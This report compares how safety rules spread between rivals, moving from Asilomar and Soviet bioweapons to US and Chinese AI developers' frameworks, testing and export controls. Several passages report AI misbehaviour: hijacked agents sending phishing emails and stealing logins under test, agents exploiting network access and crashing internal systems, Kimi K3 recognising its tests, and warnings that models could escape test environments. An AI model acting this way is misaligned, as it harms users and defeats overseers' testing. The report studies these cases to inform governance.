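Biologists wrote safety rules before any accident happened. In the early 1970s, scientists in California learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared they might create a new disease by mistake. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to pause certain experiments. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly biologists and including Soviet scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume the experiments.

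The scientists agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Low-risk work needed only ordinary laboratory practice, while riskier work needed sealed cabinets or special buildings. They could also use weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health turned these principles into detailed guidelines in 1976 and required the researchers it funded to follow them. Britain wrote its own rules, and many other countries adapted the American or British ones.

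In the late 1970s, a Soviet commission under the biochemist Alexander Bayev drew up provisional rules for recombinant DNA research. Soviet biologists knew the debate from Asilomar and from foreign journals, so this looks like learning among experts. No supplier had made the rules a condition of access, since anyone could read about the technique. The timing also supports diffusion, because the rules came soon after the technique and no disaster had forced the American or Soviet government to act.

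Following these rules also required fairly little sacrifice. Containment protected the scientists and people living nearby, and most experiments could go ahead. When the feared diseases did not appear, the American authorities began to relax the guidelines in 1978. The rules were therefore never tested at a time when following them meant losing something important. Asilomar's organisers had also kept biological weapons off the agenda, which made it easier to agree.

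### The treaty that the Soviet Union broke

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, took effect a month after the Asilomar meeting. Its members promised not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. Article X gave them a right to exchange biological knowledge and materials for peaceful purposes, much as Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty did for nuclear technology. But the biological treaty had no inspectors. A member that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

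The United States gave up little by signing the Biological Weapons Convention. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, after his advisers concluded that these weapons were unreliable and added little to a nuclear arsenal. The advisers also feared that cheap germ weapons would help poorer countries threaten the United States.

Soviet leaders made the opposite choice and around 1973 created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that hid much of an expanding weapons programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a prominent molecular biologist, had persuaded them that genetic engineering could produce better weapons. His argument also brought money to Soviet molecular biology, which had fallen far behind the West. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, some of whom worked on antibiotic-resistant strains of plague and anthrax.

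After the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak of 1979, the Soviet government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a biological weapons programme but had no proof. They learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had broken the Biological Weapons Convention.

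In the late 1970s, the Soviet Union had rules to keep engineered microbes inside its laboratories and a secret programme to turn such microbes into weapons. The same published science had made both possible. Containment protected Soviet citizens, whereas the treaty required the state to give up a weapon that its generals wanted. Some people in the programme also believed that the Americans were cheating, and without inspections nobody could prove otherwise. The leak at Sverdlovsk exposed the state to the danger of its own weapons, but the state covered it up and continued the work.

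### Gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. He used CRISPR, a gene-editing tool that American and European researchers described in 2012. The method was public and the materials were cheap. He had trained partly in the United States, where he earned his doctorate at Rice University and worked at Stanford, and his former supervisor at Rice took part in the project.

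Scientists had agreed on a rule in 2015, at a Washington summit organised by the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its American and British counterparts. The organisers declared that it would be irresponsible to create a child from an edited embryo before researchers had resolved the safety questions and society had broadly agreed. Chinese guidelines from 2003 also forbade it but carried no criminal penalty.

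More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned the experiment within a day or so of the news. In 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China's new civil code, in force since January 2021, includes a general rule on medical research involving human genes and embryos. In March 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited embryo, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

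The United States reached a similar result by a different method. In December 2015 Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and has renewed the ban in its spending laws since. The scandal can't explain the American ban, which came before it, and China's criminal law isn't copied from the American text. The American rule probably had domestic causes, and the shock of He's announcement probably explains the timing of the Chinese one. China's reputation mattered too, because foreign newspapers were asking whether it was a place for experiments that other countries forbade.

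The spread of biotechnology gave He Jiankui the means to break the rule, but it also helped produce the Chinese scientists who objected when he did. Chinese biologists published in the same journals as Americans and had helped to organise the 2015 summit. Their quick reaction is good evidence that scientists already shared the norm. The evidence about governments is weaker, because neither China nor the United States had much to gain from edited babies. Detection was also easy, since He publicised the births himself. If he and the parents had stayed silent, nobody else could have distinguished the twins from other children without a genetic test.

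### Cheap rules and visible breaches

The cases differ in what spread, who carried the rule, how easily others could see a breach and what the rule cost.

| Rule | What spread | Who carried the rule | Could others see a breach? | Did it hold when costly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection in return for nuclear exports | Reactors, fuel and training | Supplier governments and the IAEA | Often at declared sites, seldom at secret ones | Partly; suppliers made exceptions for India and Pakistan |
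| Reactor safety reviews | Reactors, which the two blocs mostly developed separately | Operators, then governments | Large accidents, yes; everyday lapses, mainly by reviewers | Partly; some dangerous reactors kept running |
| Containment of recombinant DNA | Published methods and trained scientists | Biologists and funding agencies | Rarely | Hardly tested |
| Ban on biological weapons | The same methods and skills | Governments | Rarely | No; the Soviet Union broke it |
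| Ban on babies from edited embryos | Published methods and cheap materials | Scientists, then lawmakers | Only if someone talked or tested the child | Hardly tested |

Rules lasted without much inspection when they were easy to follow or protected the people who followed them. The Soviet Union could adopt containment rules without knowing whether American laboratories obeyed theirs, because the rules made Soviet scientists safer either way. By contrast, a state that kept the ban on biological weapons while its rival cheated might be at a disadvantage. Nuclear suppliers were also tempted to break the rules while rivals lost sales by following them. But they could see the reactors their rivals were building abroad, which helped them hold each other to account.

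Wider access alone produced none of the rules that rivals kept even when doing so put them at a disadvantage. Safeguards needed suppliers who could withhold fuel or equipment, and reactor safety reviews needed an accident that nobody could hide. A rule that AI developers must test their models before release would be partly like containment, because testing protects the developer's own country, and partly like the weapons ban, because testing can delay a product while a rival catches up. Each side might test for its own sake if the delay is short, but would probably want proof that the other was testing too if the delay is long.

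Even this record may overstate how well states keep rules when violations are easy to hide. For more than a decade, outsiders could not disprove Soviet compliance with the biological weapons ban. They learned the truth because an institute director defected during a trip to Paris. Other violations may remain unknown because no insider revealed them.

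## Have American and Chinese AI developers adopted the same safety practices?

American and Chinese AI developers have made similar safety promises since 2024. The leading American companies have also published test results and the limits they use to judge those results, which few Chinese companies have done. However, some American companies have since weakened their promises. Most evidence about developers' precautions comes from what they choose to publish, because outsiders can rarely observe what happens inside AI laboratories.

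### Promises in Seoul and Beijing

A frontier safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds one. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies began publishing these frameworks in September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to write one in May 2024 by signing the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese developer among them.

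The signatories promised to say which severe risks they would consider intolerable. MLex (2025) reported that in extreme cases they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risks below their own limits. Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed in February 2025. These companies went further than their own government, which, as Siddiqui and colleagues point out, had not joined the statement that other governments issued in Seoul.

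In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The Carnegie Endowment found the wording similar to that of the Seoul commitments. Both groups of signatories promised to attack their own models to find severe threats ("red-teaming"), be open about what the models can do, and set up internal safety bodies. The Chinese commitments also cover data protection, secure infrastructure and safety research. But they don't include the Seoul promise to withhold a model that is too dangerous, so a company could keep all of them and still release a model that had failed its tests.

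Many signatories were slow to act. METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025, none of them Chinese. That same year, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* concluded that compliance with the Seoul commitments was patchy worldwide and that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled them. DeepSeek did not join a second, slightly expanded round of Chinese commitments in July 2025. Its absence may mean little, because the second round was reportedly a plan for future work and DeepSeek had already described how it was carrying out the first.

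These documents use similar words, which is the first test of a shared norm. They only partly meet the second test, a common written policy, because the Chinese commitments don't specify what a company must do after a bad result.

### China's counterpart to an AI safety institute

The second round of Chinese commitments came out under the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Its founders describe it as China's version of the AI safety institutes, which are government-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews to explain how the association began and what it does.

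CnAISDA started in February 2025, alongside an international AI summit in Paris. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Shanghai AI Lab. Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Singer and colleagues think the network structure let the government avoid choosing one institution to lead on AI safety.

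Unlike its British and American counterparts, CnAISDA doesn't test models itself. Some of its members do, but the quality of their tests is not always clear. CnAISDA's main job is to represent China in discussions abroad. Singer and colleagues believe its experts are worried about catastrophes, but that the government supported them largely because it wanted a place in those discussions.

CnAISDA has also given the experts a bigger audience at home. In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary on AI safety at Shanghai's annual World AI Conference. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned there that people might use AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. But Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* claims that a new world AI organisation would displace CnAISDA in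 its international role. China launched such an organisation in July 2026 with 29 member countries.

### What the Chinese state requires

Rules issued in July 2023 require Chinese developers to register chatbots and image generators with the government before offering them to the public. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* counted 238 systems registered in 2024 and 302 since the rules began, and compared the process to licensing. The tests for registration cover forbidden content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. A Chinese developer may therefore have to test a model more thoroughly than the law requires of an American developer, without having to test whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

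Separate official guidance addressed severe dangers. In September 2024 the standards committee TC260 published its first AI Safety Governance Framework, which briefly mentioned that AI might make weapons of mass destruction easier to build and might one day escape human control. The committee has revised it every September since. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the 2025 version divided risks into five levels, from low to extremely serious. It also warned that open-weight models could help criminals train "malicious models". The Carnegie Endowment welcomed that warning but found the proposed remedy, stronger assessments, unsatisfying.

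One of the five principles in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is preventing loss of control. The committee writes in the preface that AI has begun to improve itself, and that people should watch whether it develops beyond their ability to foresee and control it. The committee also calls innovation in AI the first priority.

The framework covers much more than American discussions of frontier risk do. A Korean commentary, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, notes that it includes threats to the state's ideology. The framework also lists foreign export controls that cut off supplies as a safety risk inherent in AI. An American and a Chinese official could therefore agree that AI safety matters but disagree about whether American chip policy is part of the problem.

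The framework is guidance that developers have no legal duty to follow. But Wen Yuheng, a Chinese law professor quoted in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), expects regulators to judge companies against it. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), from the website of China's national radio, describes a system that combines companies' own assessments with outside checks and inspections by regulators. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei of the cyberspace regulator's data centre admitted that China still lacked regular professional testing of models' safeguards.

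Binding rules have come more slowly. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, the AI clause in China's revised Cybersecurity Law created no new duties for developers. In 2026 a state research academy offered safety assessments with certificates and published results, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a voluntary scheme.

Chinese regulators have moved further on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that three government bodies issued a policy in May 2026 requiring developers to get better at detecting and stopping agents that misbehave. China is also drafting a mandatory national standard for agents.

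How much of this the laboratories adopt depends on what regulators check. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) attended the World AI Conference in July and wrote in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that Chinese laboratories mostly treated safety as regulatory compliance, and that regulators still focused more on content than on catastrophic misuse. If so, one binding test of whether models help users make biological weapons would probably change Chinese laboratories' behaviour more than another set of voluntary promises.

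### What American companies answer to

American safety practice starts with policies that companies write for themselves. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Developers can be fined for breaking their own framework, but the law largely lets them choose what goes in it and allows them to change it later. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027.

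Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed it to pausing development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. In February 2026, RSP 3.0 dropped that pledge for cases where Anthropic has no significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI made a related change in April 2025, saying it might relax its requirements if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable protections.

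Both clauses fit models of a technology race, in which having a close rival makes developers less cautious. But Anthropic and OpenAI are usually each other's closest rivals, so competition within the United States could have led to the same changes.

Regulation, by contrast, has encouraged fuller safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. One would expect this if companies adopt rules to keep access to a regulated market. But the institute thinks the frameworks have "weak teeth", because some lack numerical limits, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. It urged Anthropic to reverse its change in RSP 3.0.

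The US federal government mostly asks AI developers to cooperate. On 29 September 2026 six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. They agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce the accord in court. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes President Trump's June order on government testing as voluntary, contested and incomplete. No single American agency has clear responsibility for testing models or deciding on their release, and authority is divided in China too.

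American developers publish more about catastrophic risks than Chinese developers do, but they also have more freedom to change their own rules. Chinese developers must undergo state tests, though these mostly cover other dangers.

### Biological weapons, line by line

Mid-2025 is a good point for comparing American and Chinese developers, because two from each country published relevant documents within about three months.

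In May, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, while those who could also use the model scored 63 per cent. Anthropic applied its stricter protections because it couldn't rule out that the model was dangerous enough to require them, though it did not think the trial proved this.

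In July, OpenAI likewise treated its ChatGPT agent as if it could help a novice cause severe biological harm, though it had no definitive evidence of this.

Shanghai AI Lab, which trains its own models, published its framework with Concordia AI that month. The framework sets two limits for each danger, a "yellow line" for early warning and a "red line" for intolerable risk. The lab tested models from several developers and found none that had crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biology and chemistry.

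Z.ai released GLM-4.5 in the same period. Its technical report gave results from SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as ethics, illegal activities and mental health.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Shanghai AI Lab | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological test | Trials with people, expert probing and question sets | Expert probing and questions on planning and laboratory work | Question sets on biological knowledge and laboratory work | None in the GLM-4.5 report |
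| Result that triggers action | The model could significantly help someone with basic scientific training, or the company can't rule this out | The model could give a novice meaningful help with a known threat, or the company chooses to assume so | The model crosses a yellow or red line | No published limit |
| Action | Filters on dangerous answers and stronger protection against theft | Monitoring of conversations, account bans and stronger security | Yellow: stronger safeguards and controlled release. Red: suspension of development or release | No published rule |
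| What it published | Policy, methods and many results | Policy, methods and many results | Framework, methods and results for many companies' models | General safety scores |

Three of the four developers follow the same basic procedure. They test the model, compare the result with a limit, and add safeguards if the result is too close to that limit. They also treat uncertainty similarly. American practice therefore has a Chinese counterpart, but it comes from a state-backed laboratory rather than from the companies whose models most people use.

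Shanghai AI Lab's conclusion also had less effect than Anthropic's. When Anthropic could not rule out danger, it changed how it released its own model. Most of the models that worried Shanghai AI Lab belonged to other developers, and it could not make them act. The lab's follow-up analysis in 2026 covered cyberattacks, manipulation, deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research, but not biology.

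The table can't show what developers do in private. Z.ai may run biological tests that it doesn't publish, and American companies choose which results to release. But the public evidence isn't enough to show that American and Chinese companies in general behave the same way.

### What independent ratings add

Outside ratings suggest the main division is between a few leading American companies and everyone else. For the December 2025 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute asked a panel of experts to grade eight companies in six areas, using public information and companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek received a D, and Alibaba a D-minus.

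Two American companies did no better than two Chinese ones, although they operate under American law and could read the same research as Anthropic. Exposure to good safety practices evidently does not ensure that a developer adopts them. The index has an important bias toward disclosure. A company that tests carefully but publishes little will look careless, and Chinese companies may be used to reporting to regulators rather than the public. The institute also campaigns for stricter control of AI, so it is not a neutral judge.

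Concordia AI avoids part of this problem by testing models directly. HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會｜管住「智能體」 大會尋治理之路* (2026) reports that its monitoring covered 47 frontier models from around the world by July 2026. According to headlines from its *AI Safety in China* newsletter, safeguards against misuse were improving in May while safety against loss of control was stagnating. By August, the headlines reported that Concordia AI's risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed an important threshold. The tests can't show whether a developer's own procedures caused the behaviour they measure.

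### Holding back when it costs something

Z.ai provides the best Chinese example of a precaution that puts the developer at a competitive disadvantage. In August 2026 it delayed publishing the parameters of GLM-5.3 because of the risk of cyberattacks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. An open-weight developer depends on people downloading and building on its models, so a delay helps its competitors. Moonshot AI also took steps in the autumn to limit Kimi's usefulness for cyberattacks.

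These decisions don't yet show a general practice. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported the same month that Chinese laboratories were pressing ahead and tuning their models to be better at cyber tasks, while some American laboratories slowed their releases. Z.ai advertised that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and presented GLM-5.3 as useful to defenders.

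American companies did not always hold back voluntarily. Expert Insights' *New Chinese Open-Weight AI Model On Par With Mythos* reported that OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, and that Anthropic restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the government intervened. The article also raised the question of whether such limits could last if anyone could download an equivalent Chinese model. That concern may explain why Americans care more about Z.ai's delay than about its written promises.

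Neither side yet shows much sign of expecting the other to follow a common rule. When Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause, the Future of Life Institute objected, but the Chinese government made no known protest. In September 2026 China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger important Chinese infrastructure. He called for stronger security in China but did not accuse the American companies of breaking a rule.

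### Ideas from abroad, politics at home and a shock in 2026

Ideas from abroad best explain the wording of the Chinese commitments. The text appeared seven months after the Seoul commitments and made many of the same promises. It also came before DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, which convinced many people that China could compete at the frontier. Chinese companies therefore promised to look for severe threats before they had models that posed many of them. This suggests that the commitments came more from experts learning from one another than from companies fearing their own systems.

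The people involved also fit that explanation. Singer and colleagues trace Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, whose cause gained standing when prominent Chinese figures joined international meetings and statements. Scientists from both countries made self-replication and deception red lines in their Beijing statement, and Shanghai AI Lab later tested models for both. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the lab's director also leads TC260's working group on AI safety, so one of the experts now helps write national standards.

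The biological tests show the same influence. Shanghai AI Lab used public question sets written by Western researchers, such as WMDP, a test of knowledge useful for making weapons. Sheehan notes that Chinese policy experts readily adapt American ideas. This borrowing required access to published research, but not to American frontier models or chips.

Domestic politics better explains the rules that Chinese developers must obey. Registration began in 2023 as a way to control information, and regulators have kept extending it for their own purposes. Domestic priorities also affect which foreign ideas become policy. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI might escape control but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon.

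The Chinese government's tone changed in 2026. In July, Xi Jinping spoke publicly about losing control of AI, apparently for the first time, though contributors to DigiChina's *Forum* doubted that he meant the same danger as Western safety researchers. In September, a senior official at the cyberspace regulator warned that frontier models might escape their test environments and attack real systems. Chen's article shows that the American models behind April's jump in hacking ability had alarmed Chinese officials. TC260 emphasized automated cyberattacks in the preface to its September framework.

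Chinese officials also had their own reasons to worry about agents. Earlier in 2026, many people in China installed OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a user's own computer. The security ministry published a manual about its dangers, which drew more than a million views on one social network. It was called the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", after the program's mascot. The use of agents within China could have led to the May policy even if no American model had improved.

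American warnings sometimes only helped to publicize Chinese safety measures. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reported that on 15 September the Chinese foreign ministry cited recent alarm in the American AI industry and pointed to the new framework. TC260 had published the framework a day earlier and must have spent months writing it, so those recent warnings can't have caused it.

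There is least evidence that the two sides traded precautions with each other. China complained about export controls in a safety document, which could be preparation for a bargain. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests at the September summit. But neither government publicly offered to make its developers test more in return for something from the other.

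## What do open release and withheld access each do to safety practice?

Chinese laboratories could borrow American biological tests because researchers had published them, but access to models and chips can be restricted. A developer can publish a model for anyone to keep, or sell access that it can later withdraw, and a government can forbid sales of models or chips. In 2026 most leading Chinese developers published their models, the leading American developers sold access to theirs, and the US government tightened its controls on chips. These choices affect which precautions reach a rival, and perhaps how willing the rival is to take more of its own.

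### What a download contains

Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets its abilities and the habits its developer trained into it, including a tendency to refuse some requests. Developers usually publish documentation too. Moonshot AI, for example, published a technical report and a custom licence with Kimi K3, according to TechInformed. But anyone with a model's parameters can remove its trained safeguards.

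A closed developer's other precautions remain with the developer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes those that protected its Fable 5 model. Anthropic suspected that no company could make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around its refusals. It therefore monitored use to catch successful attacks quickly, and kept customers' data for 30 days to study those attacks. Fable 5 passed questions about cybersecurity and biology to a different model. Anthropic could also switch off the whole service, and did so in June 2026 when the US government ordered it to stop serving foreigners.

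Chinese content rules show the same division. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, describe a standard called TC260-003, under which developers sample 4,000 items from each source of training data and must reject the source if more than 5 per cent contain "illegal and negative" information. They write that a downloaded copy's answers still reflect the political content of its training data, even after researchers strip out the basic filters. Under the standard, developers should also suspend users who keep trying to obtain forbidden answers, but they can't suspend someone running a downloaded copy, because that person has no account.

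The documentation is often thin on safety. For *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville searched Chinese laboratories' technical papers for accidents with AI agents. The papers described agents that exploited network access their test environments allowed, and some that crashed internal systems. None described an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or harming an outsider's systems. Such accidents may not have happened, or the laboratories may not have disclosed them, since China's rules require them to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Z.ai published a list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, but later removed it and said future findings would appear in state databases.

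### What American and independent testers found

The main American government tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its September 2025 report, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers made plainly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of them, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

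The testers also tried to hijack AI agents by giving them malicious instructions that conflicted with the user's task. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

These results suggest that DeepSeek had put much less work into safeguards, but they don't show that open release was the reason. One of the four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, is also open-weight, and NIST's summary doesn't give its score separately. If gpt-oss resisted jailbreaks about as well as the closed models, the developers' choices mattered more than open release did.

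CAISI tested three more Chinese models in 2026, one of them with Britain's AISI.

| Model | Ability | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April | About eight months behind the American frontier | Not covered in the published results |
| GLM-5.2, reported in July | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older | Helped develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, but may have resisted hijacking and jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models |
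| Kimi K3, reported in July | Well behind the leading American models at cyberattacks | Did not stop it from attempting attacks |

To estimate the lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) borrowed a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*)).

On CAISI's published scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. Every 200 points of lead triples the odds of success, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time.

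The choice of tests made a large difference. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI's set included tests that developers could not have trained for, such as a private one in which models rewrite software in another programming language. DeepSeek's model scored 44 per cent on that test and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing the results, which makes it harder to accuse the agency of picking tests on which DeepSeek did badly.

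*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes an exercise in which models attacked a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. In another exercise, models tried to exploit 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

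Some of these comparisons are weaker than they look. The network had no defenders, and the testers could run only a selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They also switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure full ability, which makes the comparison of ability fairer but doesn't show what an ordinary customer could have done with each model.

Anzen Research, which audited Kimi K3 independently and published its logs, noted that the government test had measured what the model could do, not what it tended to do. In Anzen's own tests, the rates of misaligned behaviour and persuasion differed several-fold between two configurations of the same model. Some refusals came from the company hosting the model rather than the model itself, so people running it on their own machines might get different answers. Kimi K3 also nearly always identified the tests as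 tests, which makes its good behaviour in them less reassuring.

The politics around the first CAISI report gave Chinese readers a reason to doubt its purpose. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Besides testing models for jailbreaks and hijacking, CAISI counted how often they repeated misleading Communist Party narratives. But not all of CAISI's findings have favored American companies. In 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

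### Removing the danger before release

Since an open-weight developer can't supervise users, its most durable precaution is to keep dangerous abilities out of the model. Some Chinese developers began trying this in the autumn of 2026. Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson wrote in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent had reduced the cyberattack functions of its Hy4 model before release, and that Moonshot had done something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the parameters.

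It is unclear how well removing dangerous training data works as a safeguard. Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that Moonshot removed dangerous cyber data from a model's training, but the model still came within a few points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key benchmark. A model that is good at writing and repairing software may work out much of what the missing data would have taught it.

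The developers had several possible motives. In October China's commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The proposal could also limit the deployment of "world-leading" language models abroad. Companies may have trimmed their models in anticipation, but Z.ai had delayed GLM-5.3 in August, before the proposal. Developers may also have been responding to misuse, which had become harder to ignore. The security company CrowdStrike reported in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Alibaba may have wanted to charge for its best model. A congressional report published that November suggested that Chinese developers were starting to do this.

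These steps bring Chinese practice closer to that of Anthropic, which gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, but they don't show that the two sides share a norm. Charles Li, an analyst at the security company TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly saw cyber abilities as strategic assets that deserved tighter export controls. A government that keeps a dangerous model from foreigners to preserve an advantage may still use the model.

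### Tests, refusals and distillation

Safety tools can spread without the models they test. AISI publishes Inspect, free software that sets tasks for a model, lets it use tools and scores the results. CAISI used Inspect's standard agent to test DeepSeek V4 Pro, so American officials examined a Chinese model with British software. This shows adoption between allies, but evidence of Chinese use is harder to find, partly because anyone can download Inspect without telling AISI.

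Chinese labs clearly use Western question sets. Shanghai AI Lab's biological tests are one example, and DeepSeek reported its score on GPQA-Diamond, a Western set of difficult science questions. But companies have a better reason to publish tests of ability than tests of safety, because high ability scores attract users, while reporting how often a model helps with a crime mostly attracts criticism.

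A published test also becomes less informative as it spreads, since developers can train their models to pass it. Testing software such as Inspect avoids part of this problem, because two rivals can run the same program on their own secret questions. They would then share a method, but neither could check the other's results.

Distillation is a less voluntary way for safety behaviour to spread. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report published in November, concluded that much of China's apparent progress depended on abilities extracted from American models. It also found that American firms were helping to supply data used to train Chinese models. If so, Chinese models might have acquired some American safety behaviour along with those abilities.

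When a developer trains a student model on another model's outputs, how much safety practice carries over depends on which outputs the developer collects. The student learns to refuse if its training data include refusals. A developer that wants a model better at programming will mostly ask for code, and has little reason to keep the answers in which the original model declined to help. Filters, monitoring and account checks work outside the original model, so the student would learn nothing about them from that model's outputs.

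The evidence is indirect. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 both helped with cyberattacks, as one would expect if distillation had passed on ability without restraint. But outsiders don't know how much either model learned from American outputs, and a developer could train refusals away after copying them. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did badly at the hardest exploits. This may be because American companies block such requests, leaving a copier with few good answers to learn from. If so, American safeguards would have limited a Chinese model's dangerous abilities without making its developer any more careful.

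Safety ideas may spread better through people than through outputs. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, used to work at OpenAI. In November he warned that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do real harm. Tencent released its trimmed Hy4 model the same month. Tacit knowledge usually passes through personal links like this one, though his career doesn't prove that Tencent learned the precaution from OpenAI.

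### American controls at the end of 2026

The best American AI chip that Chinese companies could buy in November 2026 was Nvidia's H200, and they needed a licence for it. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to develop its own chips. He thought China was probably many years behind in that effort.

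Chinese companies could also get around the controls by renting chips in other countries. In mid-November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued a rule against this. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule, in force since 19 November, covers advanced chips going to a data centre anywhere in the world. The exporter needs a licence if the centre provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or other listed countries.

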